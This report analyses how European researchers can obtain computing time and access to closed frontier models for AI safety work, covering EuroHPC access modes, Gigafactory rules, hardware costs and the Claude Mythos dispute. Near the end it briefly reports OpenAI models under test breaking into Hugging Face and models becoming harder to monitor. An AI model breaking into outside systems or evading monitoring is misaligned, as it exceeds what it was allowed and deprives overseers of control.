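EuroHPC divides its share of the time on its supercomputers into access modes, each with its own users and procedure. The Playground mode gives newcomers from industry a small amount of time after a short check (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). The Fast Lane mode is for small companies that already know how to use a supercomputer (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). The Large Scale mode is for industrial projects that need more than 50,000 GPU hours (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories Access Calls*). Researchers have a separate mode (EuroHPC JU, *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, 2025), as well as older modes that EuroHPC designed for traditional supercomputing. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, publishes the 2026 calendar for the older modes.

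| Mode | Who it is for | Size and length | How EuroHPC selects | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and newcomers from industry | Small, one to three months | Eligibility and technical check, in order of arrival | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups with experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours, one to three months | In order of arrival | 4 working days |
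| Large Scale | Industry | Over 50,000 GPU hours, up to a year | Expert panel, two cut-offs a month | After each cut-off |
| AI for Science | Universities, institutes, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | Six months | Technical check and peer review, six cut-offs in 2026 | Within a month of the cut-off |
| Development | Teams preparing their code | Small, 12 months | Monthly cut-off | Within 3 weeks |
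| Regular | Larger projects, scientific or commercial | 12 months | Peer review, two cut-offs a year | Within 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Very large projects | 12 months | Peer review, two cut-offs a year | Within 6 months |

According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, machine time is free for scientific users and for small AI companies doing innovation work, while other industrial users can buy it. In return, users acknowledge the machine in their publications and write a report when the grant ends. The EU's share of the older machines is also open to users from some non-EU countries, including the UK, Switzerland, Ukraine and Tunisia.

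EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) also limits the industrial modes to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's own time and AI for Science to 25 per cent. The EU paid half the price of JUPITER, so a quarter of its share would be about 2,900 GPUs running all year, enough for some 500 projects of 50,000 GPU hours each. Safety researchers would share that time with everyone using AI in biology, climate science or any other field.

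Reviewers judge AI for Science proposals on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. EuroHPC then awards time in order of arrival. ESO would schedule the best-ranked project first, but in AI for Science a good proposal that arrives early can get the last free GPUs ahead of an excellent one that arrives late. Groups therefore benefit from submitting well before the cut-off.

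First-come allocation works well while machines have spare capacity. EuroHPC warns AI for Science applicants that high demand may close some parts of its machines. In 2026 the call listed Leonardo and MeluXina as unavailable in this access mode for that reason, according to a copy on the grants website Granted AI. A researcher who had prepared software for Leonardo's NVIDIA chips might then have had to move it to a machine with different chips.

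### What a safety researcher should apply for

A university group should normally choose AI for Science, because EuroHPC JU's three industrial modes are open only to applicants from industry. Six months is enough for most work, since the median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days. Regular access suits only a long programme, because the decision alone can take about as long as a typical project. The last AI for Science cut-off of 2026 is on 11 December.

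The group should first get a Development grant and run a small version of the experiment. This will show whether its software works on the machine and how many hours the full study needs, and it will give the technical reviewers test results to check. The group should also check the units, because the AI for Science call lists time in node hours, and a node is a server that usually holds several GPUs. On a machine with four GPUs per node, 50,000 GPU hours are 12,500 node hours.

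A start-up that evaluates models can use Fast Lane instead. Its maximum of 50,000 GPU hours is enough to run thirty 96 GB GPUs, which together can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, for about ten weeks. The earlier example, in which a team fine-tunes and tests fifty versions of a model, also takes 50,000 GPU hours.

A start-up therefore gets an answer in four working days. A university group with an identical project that misses the 30 April cut-off waits until 30 June and then up to another month, or up to three months in all. If the group wanted the hours to prepare for a 20-day evaluation of a closed model, the developer will probably have released the model by then. None of the modes in the table gives academics tens of thousands of GPU hours within days. Opening Fast Lane to them would fix this without any new procedure, though the hours would have to come out of an existing cap.

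EuroHPC exempts applications from EU-funded research projects from further evaluation and gives them priority. A safety group in a Horizon Europe project should therefore include its computing needs in the grant proposal and apply for machine time as soon as the project starts. Winning such a grant is slow, as the EU allows itself eight months between the application deadline and signing the agreement.

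### Competence Centres and Antennas

A group that has never used a supercomputer can lose weeks on the application and more on the software. More than thirty National Competence Centres, one in each participating country, help by training users, advising companies and pointing applicants to the right access mode. In Montenegro, for example, EuroCC's *EuroHPC JU Call for Proposals* explained the AI for Science call to local researchers. IT4Innovations also offers to help applicants choose a mode and points them to EPICURE, a European project whose engineers speed up users' code for free.

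The thirteen AI Factory Antennas serve countries without an AI Factory of their own. EuroHPC selected them in October 2025, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025). The EU is contributing about €55 million and the participating states are matching it, for a total of roughly €8.5 million per Antenna. Latvia's Antenna connects its users to LUMI. Malta, Cyprus and North Macedonia are linked to the Greek factory, and Moldova to one in Poland. Iceland is adding a small AI system of its own for testing and training.

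For a small state, staff may be as useful as GPU hours. An engineer at the Latvian Antenna who has already run a trillion-parameter model on LUMI can save each new group several weeks. Antennas may also provide small amounts of computing for fine-tuning and testing, which would let a group fix its software before it starts using a large grant. However, the thirteen Antenna descriptions emphasise sectors such as health, energy, agriculture and language, and none mentions testing frontier models. A government that wants this expertise would probably have to pay for a post itself.

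AI Factories have national application routes as well as European ones. Stoehr explains in slides for Austrian users that national funding agencies set the rules for the national routes, and that the Austrian factory takes applications through its existing national platform. A group turned down at European level can therefore apply for its own country's share, if there is one.

### Access rules for the Gigafactories

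EuroHPC JU expects to select the AI gigafactory sites in early 2027 and to have them operating within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so researchers will probably not use one before the second half of 2028. The Council of the European Union has already set the main rules for the EU's share of the machine time in Article 12b of the 2026 regulation.

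Under paragraph 15, the time is free for bodies governed by public law, which should include most European universities and government safety institutes. Companies pay nothing for work connected to EU-funded research, and small and growing companies also pay nothing for their own innovation work. A private non-profit evaluator does not clearly fit any of these categories. It might count as a small enterprise or join an EU-funded project, but it should ask EuroHPC before counting on free access.

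Paragraph 15 also obliges EuroHPC's governing board to reserve computing resources for EU-funded research, with guaranteed availability and priority in the queue, but it sets no percentage. Under paragraph 14, the board can write special rules for projects it considers strategic for the EU and for projects related to security. The article doesn't define "strategic" or "security". The board could plausibly treat tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks as security work without a change in the law.

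Paragraph 11 allows EuroHPC to give free machine time to European projects that develop open frontier models, after an EU-wide competition. The developers must make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and companies. Safety researchers would gain a strong European model to study, but an independent team that wanted to test it would need machine time from another source, because the free time goes to the developers.

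Under paragraph 16, the board monitors how the EU's machine time is divided among types of user and must act if the shares differ greatly from demand. The users are those in paragraph 15(a), which distinguishes them only by where they live or work. It is unclear whether the board would compare countries, companies with universities, or both. Neither comparison would show if safety projects had received no time.

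Neither Article 12b nor any of EuroHPC's current access modes reserves time for safety or evaluation work. The closest mode is AI for Science, which lists ethical AI among its areas of interest alongside foundation models and generative AI. While the regulation was under discussion, a European Parliament text (2025) mentioned that frontier models might bring new societal risks and that regions should develop them safely. The final recital contains neither point. Recitals do not create rights, but including these points would have helped anyone asking the board to reserve time for safety work.

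EuroHPC has a precedent for reserving machine time. According to Granted AI, its Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to European companies able to build a model with at least 400 billion parameters. A 1 per cent reserve for testing such models would be less than half that maximum.

### Priority for a safety institute in the UK

The UK gives a government safety body priority on national machines. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025 with 5,448 GPUs of the same type as JUPITER's, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has about a thousand Intel GPUs. When the government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the resource. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, evaluates frontier models and funds outside research.

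Priority access suits evaluation work because the institute's staff do not have to write a proposal for each experiment. When a developer offers them a few weeks with a new model, they can start testing their software the same day. But the government announced the priority without specifying a percentage of machine time, so other users cannot tell how much time they might lose, and the institute cannot count on a fixed amount.

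Outside researchers have other routes, including the institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 and offered grants of up to £1 million for work on keeping AI systems under control. Amazon's cloud division contributed up to £5 million in computing credits. At £3 an hour, a plausible price for an H100 from a large cloud company, the full £5 million would buy about 1.7 million GPU hours. Researchers who receive both a grant and credits get their funding and computing through one application, whereas a group using EuroHPC usually has to win money for salaries from one body and GPU hours from another, and one can arrive months before the other.

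Cloud credits, like the vouchers Davies and Vipra criticise, send money to a company that already dominates the market. Here the company also develops models that safety researchers may want to criticise, and it supplies computing to Anthropic, another developer. The UK could reduce this conflict of interest by also offering grant-holders time on Isambard-AI. One per cent of the machine's time is about 477,000 GPU hours a year, a little more than a quarter of what the credits would buy.

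The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended another method, in which programme directors with wide autonomy would allocate national computing to particular missions. A director who understood safety research could fund unusual ideas that a panel would mark down, but a director who did not understand the field could ignore it for years.

### What a one per cent reserve would provide

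The EU's largest possible share of a Gigafactory with 100,000 GPUs is 17 per cent, or 17,000 GPUs. One per cent of that share is 170 GPUs, which would provide about 1.5 million GPU hours a year. The governing board could divide these hours into thirty grants of Fast Lane's maximum size. Each grant could let one group fine-tune and test fifty versions of a large open-weight model.

The reserve would be smaller in the first phase, when the EU will pay each large site only €200 million over five years. At €2 an hour, that buys 20 million GPU hours a year, and 1 per cent of that is 200,000 hours, enough for four such grants. The EU's €1 billion across all seven sites would provide a million hours a year for the reserve, or twenty grants. The board would do better to create one reserve across all the sites than a separate one at each, because four grants a year would hardly justify a review panel.

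Part of what the EU buys will be ready-made services, which are of little use for interpretability or fine-tuning. The reserve is small enough that all its hours could come from the hardware portion with little effect on other users, and the board should make this a rule.

Like ESO, the board could set aside discretionary time for urgent requests. Keeping back 5 per cent of the 1.5 million hours would give it 75,000 hours, enough for about a hundred 700-hour evaluations. Researchers could then start testing a strong open-weight model the week it was released. A panel could award the remaining hours every two months, and any hours left unclaimed at the end of a quarter could go back to the general pool.

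Reserves will also lead applicants to describe ordinary work as safety research. The boundary is hard to draw, because a team that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be improving both its safety and its commercial value. Other fields will ask for reserves of their own, and if the board agreed to twenty, it could no longer freely award a fifth of the pool to the best proposals.

Whether a safety reserve is worth those drawbacks depends mostly on how often safety proposals succeed in open competition. EuroHPC could find out with little effort by labelling safety applications for a year and comparing their success rate with that of other applications. If safety proposals did as well as the rest, a faster procedure would be enough. The comparison would miss groups that never applied, so EuroHPC would also have to ask the Competence Centres and Antennas which safety groups they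 had advised and what happened to those groups' project ideas.

The EU could give safety research some access to machine time without creating a reserve for it. If the Commission funded a group of safety projects under its research programme, those projects would automatically qualify for the reserved resources in paragraph 15, without a vote on access rules.

A single state can move even faster because it decides how to use the time it buys. In June 2026, EuroHPC JU told potential bidders that public buyers would be able to allocate, resell or sublicense their hours. A small country with 250 GPUs' worth of time but only five safety groups could let researchers from neighbouring countries use the time its own groups don't need, in exchange for staff or money.

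### Signs that a method is failing

A facility can check each allocation method for a particular sign of trouble.

| Method | How it goes wrong | What a facility would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Panel ranking | Tired referees sort similar proposals almost at random | A second panel picks a very different set from the same sample |
| Distributed review | Applicants mark down their rivals | Grades are lower when reviewer and applicant work on the same topic |
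| Discretionary time | It becomes a back door for rejected projects | Most awards go to projects that a panel turned down, or to the same few groups |
| Guaranteed time for builders | Builders do the best work before anyone else gets in | Outside users get little time in the first years |
| National balancing | Weak projects replace good ones | The pass mark for one country is far below the others' |
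| First come, first served | Practised applicants crowd out newcomers | The GPUs run out soon after each opening, and the same teams keep winning them |
| Priority for one institute | It displaces other users, or holds capacity it does not use | Other users' jobs are delayed while reserved GPUs sit idle |
| Reserve for one field | Applicants relabel their work, or too few apply | The success rate is far higher inside the reserve than outside, or hours go unclaimed |

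EuroHPC already saw an early version of the first-come problem when a notice closed Leonardo and MeluXina to AI for Science. The notice shows only that demand exceeded supply. To learn whether newcomers were losing out, EuroHPC would have to compare successful applicants with those who applied too late.

A facility can see most of the signs in the table only if it keeps records of rejected applications as well as successful ones. Article 12b requires each Gigafactory's host to send the governing board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's time by 31 January every year. These will show who used the GPUs, but the grades, arrival dates and topics of rejected applications would have to come from EuroHPC's own files.

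## Buying the machines and keeping them current

An hour on a given GPU loses value every year, because each new generation of chips does more work in that time. Most of Europe's shared equipment ages far more slowly. CERN still uses its accelerator from 1959, and ESO's Very Large Telescope has been observing since the late 1990s. The ESRF opened to users in 1994 and kept its original storage ring, in which circling electrons give off X-rays, for about 25 years. It then closed for twenty months, put a new ring in the same tunnel for about €150 million, and reopened in 2020 with far brighter beams.

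Supercomputers rarely last a decade. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States opened Summit, then the world's fastest, in 2018 and switched it off in 2024.

The decline is even steeper for AI chips. EuroHPC JU has to compare Gigafactory bids that use different chips, so its tender scores each chip against the H100.

| Chip | First deliveries, roughly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 1.00 |
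| NVIDIA B200 | Early 2025 | 3.20 |
| NVIDIA GB300, in racks of 72 | 2025 | 4.55 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin, in racks of 72 | 2026 | 7.26 |

A sevenfold gain in four years means speed doubled about every 17 months. The score combines a chip's arithmetic speed, C, with the speed its memory can sustain, M, as 1/(1/C + 1/M). EuroHPC calculates this at several levels of numerical precision and takes a weighted sum. Four-bit precision carries 22.5 per cent of the weight, and the H100 scores zero on it because it has no hardware for four-bit arithmetic. The gap is therefore smaller for work that needs more precise numbers, such as reading a model's internal values.

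Memory matters as much as speed for safety work. A GB300 has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as a GPU in JUPITER, so Kimi K3.1 Pro can fit on ten GB300s rather than thirty of JUPITER's GPUs.

### The yearly cost of 1,000 GPUs

At €4–5 billion for 100,000 processors, a Gigafactory would cost €40,000–50,000 per processor, including its share of the servers, network, storage and building. EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a set of slides from March, gives a Gigafactory's power needs as 100 to 250 megawatts, or 1 to 2.5 kilowatts per processor. A small buyer with an existing hall would save on the building but pay more per chip, so €45,000 per GPU is a fair guess for a 1,000-GPU machine.

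| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, including maintenance | €45 million over five years | €9.0 million |
| Electricity | 1.5 megawatts all year at €120 per megawatt-hour | €1.6 million |
| Staff | Ten people at €90,000 each | €0.9 million |
| Total | | €11.5 million |

If the GPUs are busy 80 per cent of the time, a GPU-hour costs €1.64. Buying the machine accounts for almost four-fifths of the total cost, whereas staff are the largest item in CERN's budget. If a government pays for a GPU machine once, as if it were a telescope, the money covers only the first five years.

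Replacing the machine after three years would raise the cost to €2.50 an hour, and keeping it for seven would lower it to €1.27. But an old machine keeps using the same amount of electricity for work that a new one could do with far fewer chips. Suppose the computing a euro buys doubles every two years, which is slower than the tender's scores suggest but allows for rising chip prices. After about five and a half years, powering the old machine would cost more than buying and powering enough new chips to do the same work. Cheaper electricity would delay this.

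### Replacing a fifth each year

A facility could also spend the same €9 million each year on 200 new GPUs and retire the oldest 200. Under the same assumption, the table compares this rolling programme with buying 1,000 GPUs at the start of year 1 and replacing them all in year 6. It measures capacity in equivalents of the GPUs on sale in year 1 and assumes the rolling programme is already well established.

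| Year | All at once | A fifth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 560 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,590 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| 6 | 5,660 | 3,180 |

Over the first five years the rolling programme supplies about a quarter more computing, and its users never face a long wait for new machines. But the facility ends up with five generations of chips that do not work well together on one job. That would be a serious problem for training a large model, but many safety projects fit within 200 GPUs. Evaluations could run on the older chips, and projects that need the most memory could use the newest.

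EuroHPC has partly updated one machine in mid-life by adding to it without retiring the older chips. EuroHPC JU reports that LISA, an upgrade to Leonardo, first entered the TOP500 in November 2026, four years after Leonardo opened.

### Late delivery at the European Spallation Source

The European Spallation Source (ESS) in Lund, Sweden, will fire protons at a tungsten target to produce neutrons, which scientists use to study materials. When construction began in 2014, its members expected to pay €1.84 billion in 2013 prices and to have the first researchers using it in 2023. In December 2021 its council moved the start of user operation to the end of 2027 and added about €550 million to the budget, roughly 30 per cent of the original figure, although the two sums are in different years' prices.

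The host countries, Sweden and Denmark, agreed to pay nearly half the construction cost, much of it in cash. The other members supplied a large part of their share as in-kind contributions, meaning equipment or staff instead of money. For example, an Italian laboratory built the proton source and a Spanish one built the target wheel. Parliaments like this arrangement because the money is spent at home and national laboratories learn to build complex equipment.

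In-kind contributions also tie the schedule to dozens of institutes that the ESS does not manage. If one superconducting component arrives late, the engineers in Lund may have to postpone everything that comes after it, and they cannot simply switch to another supplier. The pandemic also caused part of the delay.

The 2021 plan moved the dates and also staged the launch. The ESS would start at 2 megawatts of beam power, reach its design level of 5 megawatts later, and bring its instruments into use in stages. Researchers would get a weaker neutron source sooner instead of waiting for the complete one.

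A consortium buying GPUs can easily copy the staged opening, because the first few racks are useful before the rest arrive. It should be more careful with in-kind contributions. If each state sends its own chips, the consortium loses the discount on a single large order and gets mixed hardware that cannot run one big job. States can more safely contribute engineers, a hall or electricity. EuroHPC JU lets public bodies give a Gigafactory land, infrastructure, specialised equipment or staff, as long as the bidder declares the contribution and it complies with state aid rules.

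A delay also reduces the value of a computer more than that of a neutron source. The ESS will be as good an instrument in 2027 as it would have been in 2023, but a GPU cluster that opened four years late with the chips originally ordered would be several times slower than a new one at the same price.

### How long EuroHPC takes

EuroHPC has delivered its large machines in a little over three years, counting from the choice of host.

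| Machine | Host chosen | Supplier contract | Inauguration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | June 2019 | October 2020 | June 2022 | 36 months |
| JUPITER | June 2022 | October 2023 | September 2025 | 39 months |

A machine's inauguration date only approximates when users get access. Researchers ran jobs on LUMI's CPUs before its inauguration, but its GPUs did not open for general use until around the end of 2022, about 42 months after the decision. At Jülich, selected teams tested their software while engineers were still building JUPITER.

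In both cases, 16 months passed between choosing the host and signing with a supplier. A new programme has the best chance of saving time in this period, because much of it is spent on agreements between governments and on the tender. JUPITER's contract specified chips of the H100's generation, and by the time the machine opened, NVIDIA was delivering the B200, which scores more than three times as high.

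The AI Factories have not been quicker at this stage. EuroHPC selected the first seven, including Luxembourg's, on 10 December 2024 (EUbusiness, *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories*, 2024). It opened the tender for Luxembourg's machine 14 months later (EuroHPC JU, *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “MeluXina-AI”*, 2026). Suppliers had less than six weeks to bid.

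### The Gigafactories, from announcement to bids

The European Commission announced InvestAI, the programme that includes the Gigafactories, in February 2025. It originally planned to mobilise €20 billion for up to five sites, with advice and possibly loans from the European Investment Bank, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. After a strong response to an informal call for interest, the Commission raised the number to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

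EuroHPC had no legal power to support such sites until the amended regulation took effect on 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In March, EuroHPC was still promising in its slides to open a call in the spring. The call opened on 30 July, almost 18 months after the first announcement.

| Source of money | Amount hoped for | Position when the call opened |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €5 billion | About €1 billion committed |
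| Participating states | At least €5 billion | Pledges for the first phase, to match the EU |
| Private investors | €20 billion | To be raised by the bidders |

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, describes each site as housing at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. The tender requires less, because its minimum for a large site is 100,000 H100 equivalents, which fewer than 14,000 Vera Rubin chips could meet. Even at €80,000 per installed chip, those would cost about €1.1 billion, so a consortium that spent the expected €4–5 billion would build far more than the minimum.

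Bidders have only a limited reason to build larger sites, because the scoring gives no extra points for size above 200,000 equivalents at a large site or 100,000 at a medium one. A site of 200,000 would have about a seventh of Colossus 2's current capacity. If all seven consortia built only the minimum, their combined 600,000 equivalents would be about two-fifths of Colossus 2's capacity.

States are backing different sizes of site. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as backers of the large sites, of which there will be at most three. The medium group is the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland, and eight mostly small states are listed as contributors. France has promised to buy €100 million of computing time from a project on its territory.

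Polarise (2026), a German cloud company, is among those who have said they intend to bid, and plans to do so as part of a consortium. Portugal's bid centres on the port of Sines, and its government would spend up to €200 million on computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). In the same article, the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy.

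The plan most relevant to small states came in mid-November. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to link sites in Oulu, Finland; Iru, Estonia; Valmiera, Latvia; and a Swedish location not yet chosen. Nokia would supply the network. All four countries are in the medium group, and one of the sites would still have to reach full scale by itself. If the bid won, Estonia and Latvia would have Gigafactory hardware at home without either paying for a whole site.

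The timetable slipped twice during the autumn. Bidding for large sites closed on 3 December 2026, and bidders for medium sites now have until 4 February 2027. When the timetable changed the second time, EuroHPC JU discarded every draft and submitted tender in its system and asked bidders to resubmit them through new links.

Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the Commission's target for opening. A consortium that signs in March 2027 and uses its full 18 months would miss that target, opening in September 2028, about 43 months after the first announcement. LUMI and JUPITER took about as long to reach their users, so bringing in private builders may produce larger machines but not produce them any sooner.

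### Dependence on American chips

Every chip in the tender's table of scores comes from NVIDIA, AMD or Google. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European chips by the second phase if they judge them mature enough, but does not require it. Consortia may buy from Europe or from like-minded countries, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. These letters cannot bind the US government, which decides whether the companies may export.

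A US rule published in January 2025 illustrates the risk. It exempted ten EU members from limits on advanced chips and capped the other seventeen at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each until the end of 2027, although approved companies could have exceeded the cap. Germany, France, Spain and Italy were among the exempt countries, while Portugal, Greece, Poland and all three Baltic states were capped. The US government withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

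Had the rule stayed in force, a large site in Portugal or Greece could have installed its first 40,000 equivalents but would have needed special approval to reach 100,000. A multinational consortium could have put its main site in an exempt country, which would have pushed the machines towards the larger and richer members. Export licences can also restrict who may use the chips, which would be awkward for a facility that promises access to researchers from many countries.

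Export restrictions mostly threaten a facility when it needs to replace its chips, because chips already delivered keep working. CERN can run its magnets for decades without a foreign government's permission, but a computing centre that replaces its machines every five years needs permission each time. Stockpiling chips helps little because they go out of date. Buying from both NVIDIA and AMD protects against shortages at one company, but both are subject to US export controls.

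Europe has some leverage, because chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced processors. A facility can also reduce the harm by testing its software on more than one type of chip. Even a complete switch to European chips would leave safety researchers' access to American closed models as uncertain as before.

### Renting instead of buying

Renting moves the risk of ageing hardware to the cloud company, which charges for taking it on. The rental price above which buying is cheaper depends on how heavily the machine is used. The table applies the earlier cost assumptions to two sizes of machine, with two staff for the smaller one.

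| Rental price per GPU hour | How busy 1,000 GPUs must be for buying to be cheaper | How busy 64 GPUs must be |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | 66% | 76% |
| €3 | 44% | 51% |
| €4 | 33% | 38% |

A shared national centre with a queue of users can reach any of these levels, but a small programme might not. If five safety groups each run one project of 50,000 GPU hours a year, they use about 45 per cent of a 64-GPU machine. Owning the machine would cost about €860,000 a year and renting the same hours at €3 each would cost €750,000, so neither option is decisively cheaper.

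The timing of the work favours renting. One of those projects takes 33 days on the 64 GPUs, and the other four groups would have to wait. The group could instead rent 300 GPUs and finish in a week, if the cloud company has that many free. Large blocks of new chips can be scarce, and cloud companies often want customers to commit to months or years of rental.

Such a commitment brings back the problem of ageing hardware. In the Gigafactory tender, bidders must quote an hourly price for each type of chip that holds for the whole contract. A state would pay as much for an hour in the fifth year as in the first, even though newer chips might by then do several times the work. The fixed price protects the state if prices rise. EuroHPC JU also requires the price per unit of performance in the second phase to be no higher than in the original offer, but this rule covers only new purchases. A state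 negotiating its own contract could ask for the right to move its remaining money to newer chips after two or three years.

EuroHPC's machines are free for academic researchers, so a small programme should pay only for what EuroHPC cannot supply in time. Sixteen GB300-generation GPUs would hold the largest open-weight model and leave room to run it. At the same €45,000 each, they would cost about €170,000 a year with electricity, plus part of an engineer's salary. Groups could write and debug their tests on them all year and take long projects to EuroHPC. When a developer gives them early access to a model that they need to compare with open-weight ones, they could rent a few hundred GPUs for a week or two.

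## Obtaining access to closed frontier models

Even a state with thousands of GPUs can use a closed model only on its developer's terms. European authorities faced this limit in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September to try the model, although JUPITER surely has enough GPUs to run it many times over.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

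In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find security flaws in software better than most people can. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. It started Project Glasswing, which gave access to twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other unnamed organisations.

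The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and published its findings about a week after the announcement. It saw a significant advance over earlier models but could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Officials elsewhere in Europe knew much less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites Politico interviews with eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it.

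ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning to join Project Glasswing, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic but did not get access. The Commission may never have formally requested access. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, dodged that question at a press briefing, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

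OpenAI approached the Commission on its own initiative. In May, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to offer access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission welcomed the offer but had not yet decided which of its departments would use the model. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, also reports that Regnier warned Anthropic that once the AI Office could enforce the AI Act in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

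On 2 June the White House issued an executive order asking developers to show certain models to the US government before anyone else. The preview is voluntary, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified. Anthropic widened access to Mythos the same day, and at about that time it promised ENISA access. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because it saw no simple way to comply otherwise. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes this sequence.

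Some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA was cut off, although it may never have had a working account. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, 2026, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*).

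ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners had received it. The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) also reports that the agency already had OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but had not given ENISA access to it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

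Computing power played no visible part in this. The British institute got access early because it had more than 100 technical staff, £100 million of public money and a record of testing earlier models. The EU's AI Act was of little help in April. The Commission could not yet enforce it, and Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, told Politico that its obligations did not bind Anthropic because Mythos was not on the market.

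### What each route provides

Voluntary agreements have produced the most testing so far. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, some of them before release. Such an agreement lets the institute's own staff choose the tests and start them before public release. But the developer can narrow or end access, and an institute with no legal powers can only object. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements.

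The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a power to demand access, which the AI Office exercises on its behalf. Under Article 92 the Office may evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations. One is when the documents it has obtained under Article 91 do not settle whether the developer is following the rules. The other is when it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A case would go roughly like this:

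1. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its own tests and safeguards.
2. It consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
3. The Commission sends a request that gives its legal basis, reasons and a deadline.
4. The developer opens the model through an API (the channel through which software sends a model its inputs) or by other technical means, which can include source code.
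5. AI Office staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, run the tests.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since 2 August 2026. This year's amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay the powers over general-purpose models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

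It is less clear how early the Commission can use this power. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release. However, the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) cites a New York Times finding that this exclusion left it unclear whether the Act covered a July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap slightly by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service in the EU. The power is therefore strongest after release, when it is too late for safety researchers to find faults before they reach the public.

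The AI Office also has few people to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and the New York Times counted about 40 in the safety unit in September. In autumn 2025 the Office was struggling to hire because EU pay scales are rigid and recruitment takes months.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from that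 month in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet used Article 92.

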